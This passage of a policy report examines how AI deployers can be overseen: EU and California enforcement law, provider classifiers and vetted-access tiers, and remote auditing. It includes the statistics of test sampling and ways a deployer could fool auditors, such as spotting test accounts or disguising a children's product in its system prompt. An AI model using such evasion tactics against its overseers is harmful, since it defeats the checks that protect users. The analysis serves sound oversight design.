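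For high-risk systems, the school's duties resemble Anthropic's rule on human review. The people who oversee the system need the competence, training and authority to do so. The school must also keep the system's operating logs for six months, far longer than the 30 days for which OpenAI said it would keep API data. These logs need not contain whole conversations. If the school substantially modifies a high-risk tutor or puts its own name on it, it takes on the system provider's duties.

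### Inspection on site and at a distance

The AI Office supervises the models. It can demand documents, test a model through its API or source code, and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. National *market surveillance authorities*, which police product safety, supervise most of the systems that other companies build on those models.

These authorities get most of their powers from Regulation 2019/1020, an EU law on product inspection that Article 74 of the AI Act extends to AI systems. They can require documents and data, inspect a business without warning, enter its premises to collect evidence, and order it to correct, withdraw or recall a product. They can also buy a product under a false identity and take it apart. Article 74 applies these powers to everyone with duties under the Act, so an inspector could visit the school as well as the tutor company.

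Under Article 74, authorities may use two of the powers remotely. The first is to carry out unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks. The Act doesn't explain how to inspect a site remotely, but presumably an official could call the company unannounced and ask it to share a screen or open its logs. The second is to obtain and examine samples under a false identity. To examine an AI tutor, for example, an official could open an account as an invented pupil and talk to it for an hour.

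For high-risk systems, authorities can also demand full access to the system provider's documentation and to the data it used to train and test the system, through an API where appropriate. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods of testing have failed or proved insufficient. If an investigation stalls because the tutor company lacks information about the underlying model, the authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The model provider's own auditor would rarely have this problem, because the model provider already has the information.

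These legal powers exceed anything in the invented four-tier scheme for the tutor. There is no record yet of how well they work on high-risk systems, because the main duties do not start until December 2027. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

### Whom American law reaches

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices by almost any business, as it did against Rite Aid. It can demand documents but has no programme of regular AI inspections, so it mostly acts after something has gone wrong. California also directly regulates one kind of deployer, companies that offer companion chatbots. SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires them to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a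 break. The law relies on annual reports and private lawsuits rather than inspections.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws, both about auditors. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will publish criteria for their competence and independence, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation if, for example, an auditor misrepresents its findings or hides a conflict of interest. An auditor may take payment from the company it assesses as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but like any supplier it still has an interest in being hired again.

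Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the law the first framework of its kind in the nation. But no developer or deployer has to use it. The text expressly rules out any requirement to hire a designated auditor or undergo an audit as a condition of doing business in California. CIO Dive noted that companies could already seek independent testing. The law does give deployers one modest incentive, because if they are sued over harm from their use of AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

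An earlier version of SB 813 came closer to creating audit tiers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have created a commission to set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for assessing AI systems. The enacted law contains neither standard.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and members of the public can report misconduct. The penalties are removal from the register and referral to the state's Attorney General. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the term has the same scope in AB 1405, a firm that only checks deployers against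 Anthropic's usage policy would not have to register.

Neither law therefore places a safety duty on deployers. California has begun to license inspectors but doesn't require any company to accept an inspection. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, considers a fuller version of this approach, which she calls regulatory markets. Under this system, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and companies must buy supervision from a licensed regulator of their choice. The state would need fewer technical staff, since it would supervise perhaps a few dozen regulators instead of many thousands of deployers. But it would have to stop the regulators from competing to be the most lenient.

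### Putting the duty on the model's developer

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, want the law to require companies that develop AI models to limit the risks that other businesses create with those models. They would start with voluntary guidance for those businesses and regulate them directly only if evidence of harm called for it.

The paper covers *downstream developers*, meaning anyone who modifies another company's model, for example by *fine-tuning* it (training it further on a smaller set of data) or by adding *scaffolding* (software around the model that lets it act as an agent). It excludes businesses that use a model as it is, but counts some kinds of prompting as modification, so a homework tutor with an elaborate system prompt is a borderline case. The paper mainly addresses severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or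 cyberattacks, so its argument needs some adjustment before it applies to a tutor.

One argument against regulating each of these businesses is that there are so many. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Users of such services range from single programmers to multinational corporations, so one set of duties would suit few of them. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the law in the hope that nobody would check. Qualified people are also scarce. If thousands of businesses had to write a formal argument that their product was safe, there might not be enough experts to write the arguments well or enough officials to read them.

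Downstream developers may also be unable to comply with the law. Many can access the model only through an API. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards. A small company could cause such a fault and have no way to detect it.

The model's developer has more money and information. Williams and colleagues suggest that the law could require it to test how others might make the model more dangerous, vet customers before allowing risky modifications, and monitor for forbidden ones. If it found a forbidden modification, it would have to tell the regulator, revoke the customer's access, or both. It might also have to refuse customers that had breached their obligations elsewhere. This would require a central register of offenders, so that a business banned by one provider could not simply sign up with another.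 Removing access would then be partly a legal duty, and providers would find it harder to overlook a valuable customer's violations.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Providers might forbid useful modifications to protect themselves, or store customers' conversations for long periods as proof of monitoring. Providers could not foresee every dangerous change, and most of these controls don't work on a model that anyone can download. A regulator with authority only over the provider would also have no direct way to stop a deployer that the provider had failed to stop.

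They therefore outline a narrow set of direct duties for later use. The duties would apply to a downstream developer that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or had other reason to think it had created an unacceptable risk. The developer would have to register with the authority and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it. The duties would probably not cover the tutor company, which adds safeguards without removing any. A similar trigger for ordinary consumer products would have to depend on the users' age or the decisions at stake.

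### When a rule for one company changes what the other does

Rules that apply only to deployers can have a further drawback. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) analyses it using game theory. The game has two companies, a model maker that builds a general-purpose AI model and a deployer that adapts it for a particular market. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The companies agree how to divide the revenue, and the model maker then decides how much to invest in safety. The deployer sees that investment and either adds its own or withdraws, in which case neither company earns anything.

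In the simplest version safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Call the level that the model maker reaches β₀ and the level of the finished product β₁. If the model maker receives a share δ of the revenue, the profits are:

Model maker: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Deployer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each company. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so each improvement costs more than the last. The figures below use these formulas with r, c₀ and c₁ set to 1 and the revenue split equally.

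| Minimum level of safety | Model maker contributes | Deployer adds | Finished product | Model maker's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the deployer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the model maker | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the model maker and 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

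The second row shows that a minimum of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, even though the companies would reach 0.50 without it. The model maker knows that the deployer must get to 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops investing and still collects half the revenue. The deployer does nearly twice as much safety work for almost no profit. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this way, and near the bottom of that range the product ends up about a quarter less safe than with no rule. Below the range, the model maker does better by ignoring the rule and investing as before.

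A strict rule for the deployer makes the product safer, as the third row shows. The model maker contributes a little more than it would without a rule, but only enough to keep the deployer in business, so the deployer's profit falls to zero. A rule for the model maker alone leaves the deployer's effort unchanged, so all of the gain in safety comes from the model maker.

Both companies gain the most over having no rule when each has to meet a suitable minimum. They could agree to the same investments without a rule, but the deployer moves last and would have a reason to break the agreement. Once the model maker had invested 0.5, the deployer would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised, which would leave the model maker with the poor profit in the fourth row. The model maker expects this and invests less from the start. A binding rule for both companies removes the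 deployer's incentive to add less than it promised.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the deployer backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also solved 49,686 numerical cases of a version in which the companies invest in both performance and safety, and found some rules that were harmful and others that left both companies better off. In a separate analysis, they varied how much investing in both at once raises or lowers a company's costs. When only the deployer had to meet a minimum safety level in that analysis, the model maker consistently invested in performance alone, and the deployer brought safety up to the required level.

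In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer cautions that the model does not measure the effects of any existing law or show whether audits work better than alternatives such as liability. It also assumes that either company can supply the same kind of safety. This is partly true of an AI tutor, whose maker can add a filter if the underlying AI model answers too freely. But Anthropic can't check a pupil's age at sign-up, and an age check won't fix a badly trained AI model. The less the two companies' safety work overlaps, the less one can cut back on its own when the other faces a rule. The model also assumes that the regulator enforces every rule perfectly, but the main difficulty with deployers is that nobody can easily see whether they comply.

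Even so, the result is relevant to enforcement by providers, who write the usage policies that deployers must follow. In the theoretical model, the provider profits from making its policy fairly strict because the deployer does most of the extra work. Real providers have asked much less of deployers, perhaps because deployers can switch to a competitor, whereas the theoretical model has only one provider. Whatever the reason, a provider's own policy does not hold the provider to a minimum standard set by anyone else. The EU places duties on both providers and deployers, and the model providers' duties are scheduled to take effect first.

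### The provider's answer on speed and reach

Supporters of provider enforcement can reply that public enforcement takes too long. Rite Aid used its facial recognition systems from 2012 to 2020, and the ban came three years after it stopped. The EU's procedures are faster but still slow for software. When a national authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the Act, it can give the company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw the system. Before taking a measure, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip this in an emergency. A tutor that holds 150,000 sessions a week would hold about 450,000 in 15 working days, whereas the provider could stop it the same afternoon.

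Authorities also have trouble enforcing rules against a toymaker on another continent. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and those with high-risk systems must appoint a representative there, but a careless toymaker may not do so. Officials can order shops and websites to stop selling the toy, but they would need the provider's help to disable the AI in toys already sold.

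This is a good argument for letting providers act first, but a weaker one for letting them make the final decision. Once a provider had suspended a dangerous product, a public authority could compel disclosure of the records, hear the deployer's case and decide whether the ban should apply to every provider. The authority would still depend on how well the provider knew its customers. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Fast Company Middle East reports that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone.

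## The case for building safeguards into the model and its API

Anthropic was able to withdraw two models from every customer in June 2026, without inspecting or persuading any deployer, because the models ran on its own or its cloud partners' servers. On another view of enforcement, a provider should use this control to make its model hard for any customer to misuse, and leave the deployer's staff, software and procedures alone. The deployer answers for those to the courts and regulators, as any business does. Similarly, a van-hire company can fit speed limiters without inspecting its customers' warehouses, and the police deal with how the customers drive.

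OpenAI and Anthropic both keep usage policies, so no large provider relies only on safeguards built into the model and its API. But both companies have largely adopted this approach against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and OpenAI has publicly defended it for a military contract.

### What control at the source offers

A provider that relies on audits must first learn that a company like the toymaker PIRG invented exists and what it sells. A filter built into the API applies from the company's first request, even if the company buys through a reseller and the provider never learns its name.

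A safeguard in the API can stop a bad answer before a pupil reads it, whereas an auditor might discover it only months later. When the provider corrects a weakness it found in one product, every other product on the same model gets the correction too.

A provider that audits its customers has to judge other firms, some of which compete with its own chatbot. It has to decide whether a company trains its reviewers properly and whether a missed deadline deserves suspension. When the provider blocks an answer, it decides only what its own model will supply. Anthropic tells customers that a blocked request does not by itself mean they have broken the usage policy, so it can block a request without accusing anyone.

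Building safeguards into the model and its API would save small deployers the most, because an audit costs them more per user, while a provider can spread the cost of one filter over all its customers. In the game-theory model by Laufer and colleagues, a minimum standard for the model maker alone did not reduce the deployer's own effort, which also gives some support to this approach.

### How a classifier blocks a request

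Most of these safeguards depend on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how one of them works. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic feared it could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. When the biology classifier detects a forbidden task, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so the user still gets an answer, though a less expert one.

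To build the classifier, Anthropic writes rules that separate permitted from forbidden content, produces training examples from the rules, and trains and tests the classifier on them. The classifier can still block a harmless question or let a dangerous one through. Anthropic chose to risk blocking harmless questions and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. AI researchers objected as soon as they learned of the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

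In August Anthropic retrained the classifier on narrower rules, and in its own tests the number of rerouted biology requests fell by about 85 per cent. Many of the requests that Anthropic now thought Fable 5 could safely answer came from people who wanted to understand a blood test or learn some biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development.

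A mistake in a safeguard that applies to every customer affects all of them at once, while an unfair audit harms one deployer. From June to August, the first biology classifier led to worse answers for anyone with a biology question, presumably including the pupils of any science tutor built on Fable 5.

Cybersecurity is harder still, because a request to break into a network can read the same whether it comes from a thief or from a firm hired by the network's owner to test it. In mid-2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of its strongest cyber capabilities. A better classifier will not fully solve this problem if the text doesn't reveal who is asking or why.

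### Looser safeguards for approved customers

Providers therefore block the riskiest work by default and lift some blocks for vetted customers. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers.

| Tier | Work that Anthropic permits | Who can apply | What applicants must show | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a weakness is real | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work. Organisations also attest to basic login and key security | No default limit |
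| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and the writing of attack tools | Organisations | A record in security testing, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report. They also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, and a list of the work that Red Team Access does not allow. The US government takes part in the review | 25 |

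Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 at different levels of access, using ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. It ran each challenge five times at each level. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026).

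The model was the same each time, so a provider can evidently give customers very different capabilities by changing their account settings. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company now sells one model under two names with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved customers. The test is weaker evidence that the blocks would stop a determined criminal, because it measures skill at attacking systems, and a criminal would also try to disguise each step as routine maintenance.

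The exceptions are valuable. Under Project Glasswing, an earlier access scheme that Anthropic has merged into the programme, selected organisations used Mythos models on their own systems. Help Net Security reports that the organisations found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. A uniform block would have prevented much of that work.

Biology has similar arrangements. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals access to its models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety, security and intended use before admitting it to a comparable program, according to *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Admitted institutions get more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and military uses, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse.

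#### How vetting returns

These programmes weaken the claim that building safeguards into the model and its API lets a provider stay out of its customers' business. Before loosening its cyber safeguards, Anthropic asks about an applicant's staff, devices and past work, much as an auditor would. It can check some of the conditions itself. Its console keeps the looser safeguards switched off until the customer's API keys meet the programme's rules, and a company that exceeds its user limit loses the looser safeguards everywhere until it is back within the limit. But Anthropic can't tell from the console whether a company ran background checks, so it relies on attestation.

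The rules are strictest for deployers. Approval covers only a company's own security work, so the company must apply separately for each service or product it offers customers. It must explain how the service runs and what customers receive, and name an officer who signs for it. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. A company that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme. This review process is similar to the production review that OpenAI abandoned in 2022.

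Anthropic also doesn't rely on automatic blocking alone once it has loosened the safeguards. It requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Most customers of Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, cannot join because the service doesn't yet support human review of the conversations that classifiers flag.

Still, far fewer companies go through this vetting than would face a general audit, and those that do have asked for more than ordinary access. A rejected applicant keeps ordinary access and can apply again after seven days. Both provisions matter because Anthropic expected to make mistakes. An earlier version of its programme page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, warned that the company would occasionally turn down eligible applicants and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked.

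### Cloud-only deployment in place of inspection

Classifiers protect a model only if the customer cannot remove them. A business that runs a model on its own computers can switch off the filters around it, and the provider would have to inspect those computers to find out. If the model stays in the cloud under the provider's safeguards, that inspection is unnecessary.

OpenAI made this argument about a customer it could hardly have inspected at will. In February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified work at the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses OpenAI wanted to rule out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also criticised other AI companies for reducing their safeguards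 in national-security work and relying mainly on usage policies.

Under the agreement, the models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI runs the classifiers and can update them. It does not supply versions without safety training or install models on *edge devices*, which are computers at the place of use, such as one aboard a drone. OpenAI concluded that it could "independently verify" that nobody crossed its three lines.

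The cloud arrangement lets OpenAI know which model the Department is using and whether the classifiers are on, but it gives a weaker guarantee about how the answers are used. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an edge device. That is plausible for a drone that must keep flying when an enemy jams its radio link, but a weapon with a working connection could act on instructions from a model in the cloud. Surveillance is harder to detect. A request to summarise the movements of twenty people might belong to a lawful foreign investigation or to the illegal monitoring of Americans, and the classifier may receive the same words in both cases.

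OpenAI relied on staff and contract terms as well as the cloud. Its engineers with security clearances work alongside the Department, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The contract limits how the Department may use the models, and OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Department broke those terms. On 2 March, days after announcing the agreement, OpenAI published additional wording that forbids the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. This wording would have added little if the classifiers could have recognised every forbidden use. Embedding staff with a customer is also more intrusive than most audits. Because the work is classified, outsiders must rely on what OpenAI and the Department say about how well the safeguards perform.

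### What the API can enforce for the homework tutor

The military contract and the homework tutor pose the same problem, because the provider controls the model's answers but not what surrounds them. Most of the tutor company's duties towards children fall outside the API.

| Duty | What the provider can do through the API | What remains with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sexual content and encouragement of self-harm from pupils | Block the request or the answer | Its own filter, and anything it shows pupils from another source |
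| Tell pupils that they are talking to an AI | Train the model to say so when a pupil asks | The notice on the screen |
| Check ages | Apply a stricter filter when the company marks a user as a child | Finding out whether the user is a child |
| Obtain parental consent | Nothing | Asking the parent, or the school where the law allows, and keeping proof |
| Handle complaints | Nothing, unless pupils can also report to the provider | Reading each complaint, replying and correcting the fault |
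| Respond to a pupil who mentions suicide | Have the model give a helpline number and flag the conversation | Making sure that a trained person reads it and acts |

Even the first duty is only partly enforceable. Instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whoever receives them, so a provider can block them for everyone. But a strict diet plan may be reasonable for an adult and harmful to a twelve-year-old girl. A default set for adults gives the tutor's pupils too little protection, and one set for children makes every adult product worse. Providers also have not tried to block everything. When Anthropic introduced stricter classifiers in 2025, it told TIME that it was aiming only at "the most pernicious" misuses (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

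The provider could solve part of this problem by asking each deployer at sign-up whether its product is for children, and applying a stricter filter if it is. This would involve much less than an audit. But most of the companies in PIRG's test did not ask, and a toymaker that wanted a livelier toy could lie to avoid the stricter filter.

Leaving the remaining duties to the law works better for some duties than for others. American law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13, and the Federal Trade Commission can punish those that don't. No comparable rule sets how quickly the maker of an algebra tutor must read a conversation about self-harm.

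Supporters of safeguards at the source reasonably reply that audits should cover only this remainder. An auditor would no longer need to judge the model's general safety, for which there is no agreed test. The auditor could instead try to open an account as a nine-year-old, ask for the consent records of thirty pupils, or file a complaint and time the response. These checks would cost less than a full audit, and their results would be harder to dispute. Responsibility would also be clearer, because the provider would answer for what its model says and the company would answer for which users it admits and what its staff do.

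The division is imperfect in practice because the provider's filter for children works only if the company correctly marks which users are children. A false age check would switch off a safeguard the provider believed it controlled. The company also writes the system prompt and decides which earlier conversations the tutor remembers, and both can change how the model behaves. The smaller audit would therefore still need some long test sessions with the finished tutor, though far fewer than if the provider supplied no filter.

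## What a provider can check without visiting

A provider with thousands of deployers in dozens of countries will do nearly all of its audits, broad or narrow, remotely. It can use API traffic, conversations with the finished product, the deployer's records, video interviews and reports from outsiders. A deployer can distort most of this evidence, and for some duties the evidence hardly shows whether the deployer has complied.

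### Traffic and system prompts

Traffic is the easiest evidence to collect, because the provider already handles it and the deployer cannot withhold it. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use of the company's models to enforce its usage policy.

A provider can learn more from the system prompt than from the conversations, because a deployer has to describe its product to the model to make it work. A toymaker could claim at sign-up to be building a coding tool, but it would probably have to tell the model to talk like a teddy bear to a four-year-old. A provider could search system prompts for words such as "toy" and "pupil" and compare the results with what deployers declared. This would catch careless companies, but a dishonest one could avoid detection by asking for "short words and a cheerful tone" without mentioning children.

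Traffic can also make a product look better or worse than it is, because the deployer's software may change the model's answers before anyone receives them. If the deployer filters out every harmful answer, the provider's records still contain them all. The software can also replace a sensible answer with a bad one. IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'* describes a BBC reporter's test of My Baby Bunny, a plush toy. The reporter asked what the word "sexual" meant, and the toy replied that it couldn't help "with killing you" and advised contacting the emergency services. The provider has a record of that reply if the model wrote it, but if the toymaker's software inserted it as a stock message, the provider may instead have a record of a sensible answer that the reporter never heard.

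Monitoring traffic doesn't guarantee that the provider finds a problem first. In November 2025, OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a teddy-bear maker in Singapore, after PIRG reported that FoloToy's Kumma bear explained how to find and light matches and talked at length about sex. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) said that the company monitors every developer on its API, but didn't say whether that monitoring had flagged the bear before PIRG did.

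A provider can search its accounts for a particular company but may find nothing even if the company is using its model. The Alilo bunny purportedly runs on the mini version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*. OpenAI told Harding that it had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. The key on a request identifies an account, not a website, so OpenAI presumably meant that no account used an Alilo email address or that no requests came from Alilo's servers.

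That would be true if the toy's marketing were false, but also if Alilo had signed up under another name or bought access through an intermediary such as Microsoft's cloud service, which sells OpenAI's models separately. The first case is the only one in which OpenAI would have had nothing to enforce.

### Test purchases and test conversations

A tester who buys the product hears what a child would hear after all filtering. The tester can also notice things that never pass through the API, which a provider could miss even if it read every conversation. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, unexpectedly took photos of a PIRG researcher, even in "Minor Mode", which its maker claims prevents new photos.

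Repeat tests show whether a fix worked. After PIRG first tested Alilo's bunny in 2025, the company said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, and it told researchers where to look for bleach and knives. FoloToy's bear had improved and cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. A provider that relied on the two companies' assurances could not have known which toy had improved.

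A small campaign group can run such tests. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, describes one by the British group Alliance 4 Children. An adult spoke to a plush bunny as a young child would, and the toy gave sexualised answers. The government, Amazon and eBay began investigating, and Amazon started to remove the toy from sale.

A failed test proves that the product can fail, but not how often it does so with real children. An adult tester who knows which subjects cause trouble will find faults that few four-year-olds would trigger, and may miss others because no adult talks quite like a four-year-old.

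Testing a product also doesn't reveal whose model it uses. After OpenAI suspended its access, FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. Futurism's *Model Behavior* considers three explanations: FoloToy was lying, it had opened a new account under another name, or it was using one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download.

A provider could often find out whether a toy uses its model by buying one and testing it. An employee would say an unusual sentence to the toy, such as "my purple grandmother keeps eleven submarines", and note the time. The provider would then search its recent traffic for those words. A match would identify the account behind the toy, or at least the reseller's account. Finding no match would prove less, because the toy might transcribe the sentence wrongly, the account might have zero data retention,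 or the requests might go through a cloud company that keeps its own records. It would still be better evidence than a search for the maker's domain.

### How many tests an auditor needs

Suppose a share *p* of a product's sessions violates the standard, and an auditor runs *n* test sessions. Each test has a probability of 1 − *p* of finding nothing, so the probability that at least one test finds a violation is:

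1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a violation rate of 1 per cent, an auditor who runs 300 tests has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one violation. At 0.1 per cent, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests for the same chance. The table applies the formula to the invented homework tutor, whose pupils hold 150,000 sessions a week.

| Sessions that violate the standard | Violations per week | Chance that 300 tests find at least one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
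|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,500 | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 150 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 15 | 3% | 29,956 |

A few hundred tests will expose a bad product but usually miss a fault that affects 150 sessions a week. Larger samples take a long time to test because each session has to be long. If each lasts an hour, 3,000 tests would take one full-time tester about 20 months. Software can hold many typed conversations at once, but a toy that only listens and speaks is slower to test.

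The formula also depends on several assumptions that an audit may not meet.

#### The deployer cannot recognise the tests

Remote testing assumes that a deployer treats the auditor's accounts like any other user's, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. A deployer could apply a stricter filter to accounts it believed belonged to the auditor. Volkswagen similarly admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

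Suppose the tutor fails in 1 per cent of ordinary sessions but never in a session the company recognises as a test. If the company recognises half of the 300 tests, the auditor's chance of finding at least one failure falls from 95 per cent to 78 per cent. If it recognises nine in ten, the chance is 26 per cent, and if it recognises all of them, the chance is zero.

The tutor's auditor would have particular trouble staying hidden, because the company sells only to schools, so the auditor can't sign up directly. If the company creates the test accounts, it can identify them. The auditor could instead ask several schools to add an invented pupil to a real class, and vary the pupil's spelling, subjects and hours of use.

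The provider can also look for signs of cheating in its traffic. If the invented pupils' requests arrive with a longer system prompt than everyone else's, the company should have to explain why. The provider could not detect a stricter filter on the company's own servers this way.

#### The tests resemble real use

The formula assumes that auditors draw their tests at random from the kinds of sessions that real pupils hold. Random testing is very inefficient for rare subjects. If one session in a thousand turns to a forbidden subject and the tutor mishandles 1 per cent of those, it fails in one session in 100,000. An auditor would need about 300,000 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but only about 300 if every test raised a forbidden subject.

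Targeted tests work only if testers raise the chosen subjects the way pupils do. The tests measure the failure rate only within those subjects, so the auditor has to estimate separately how often pupils raise them.

#### The tests are independent and the product stays the same

An auditor who asks the same ten questions 30 times each learns a lot about how the product handles those ten, but nothing about the other questions that 300 different tests would cover. The result also applies only to the version tested. The failure rate may change if the company rewrites its system prompt or the provider replaces the model.

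#### The auditor recognises a violation

If a tester overlooks half of the bad answers, the auditor needs twice as many tests, just as if the failure rate had been halved. Mildly bad advice is easier to overlook than an obscene word.

The standard must also state what failure rate it allows. If it allows failure in one session in a thousand, an auditor who runs 300 tests per product and rejects any product after one bad answer will reject about a quarter of the products that are exactly at the limit. One bad answer should therefore lead to more tests, unless it is so dangerous that the standard allows no answers of that kind.

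A provider that retains traffic can avoid some of these problems by sampling real conversations. The deployer can't give them special treatment because it doesn't know which ones the provider will read. But the conversations involve real people, many of whom may be children, and the provider still doesn't know what the deployer's filter did afterwards.

### Documents and logs

Documents show what a company intended to do. A written procedure for conversations about suicide is useful evidence, since a company without one probably handles those conversations badly. But a company can write a good procedure in an afternoon, so the auditor needs logs to find out whether staff followed it.

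Unlike most auditors, a provider can compare a deployer's logs with its own records. If the tutor company produces records of 9,000 requests for a day on which the provider billed it for 12,000, a quarter are missing. A company that deleted embarrassing conversations before an audit would have to explain the gap. Under zero data retention, the provider can still compare the number and timing of requests, but not their text.

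Logs are weaker evidence that someone has reviewed the model's output properly. A clerk who approves four hundred rankings an hour spends nine seconds on each, and a log would show this. But once clerks know that the auditor checks times, they can leave each case open for two minutes while they do something else. The share of recommendations that a reviewer overrules is also ambiguous, because a reviewer who changes nothing may be careless or the recommendations may be good.

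An auditor could test human review by planting errors, much as airport X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a gun or a knife into a picture of a passenger's bag to see whether the screener notices. A landlord's software, for example, would show the clerk 30 invented applications in which the model had made a mistake, such as confusing monthly with yearly income, and the auditor would count how many the clerk corrected. The company would have to cooperate, and it could warn its clerks that a test was coming. The results would still be much better evidence of the quality of review than a log of clicks.

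### Interviews and live video

An auditor can call a reviewer and ask them to explain a past decision to check whether they understand it. The auditor should keep managers off the call and choose the decisions during it so that nobody can rehearse.

An interview with management is less useful for facts that the auditor can't check. When WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, bought and tested several AI toys, an engineer at the company behind the Miko Mini robot phoned from Mumbai to describe its safety practices. The company's engineers said they had designed the robot's model from scratch rather than adapting a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT. That may well be true, but a phone call can't confirm it. An auditor would want to watch an engineer open the code and trace a question to the model that answers it, but the engineer could still show code that the toys don't run.

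#### What the FDA learned from remote assessments

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried remote assessment on a large scale. In March 2020 it postponed most routine inspections of drug and medical-device factories because of the pandemic. It relied more on testing imported products and on demanding records, a power it had held over drug makers since 2012. From 2021 it also offered "remote interactive evaluations", in which companies showed officials their premises by live video, shared their screens and answered questions.

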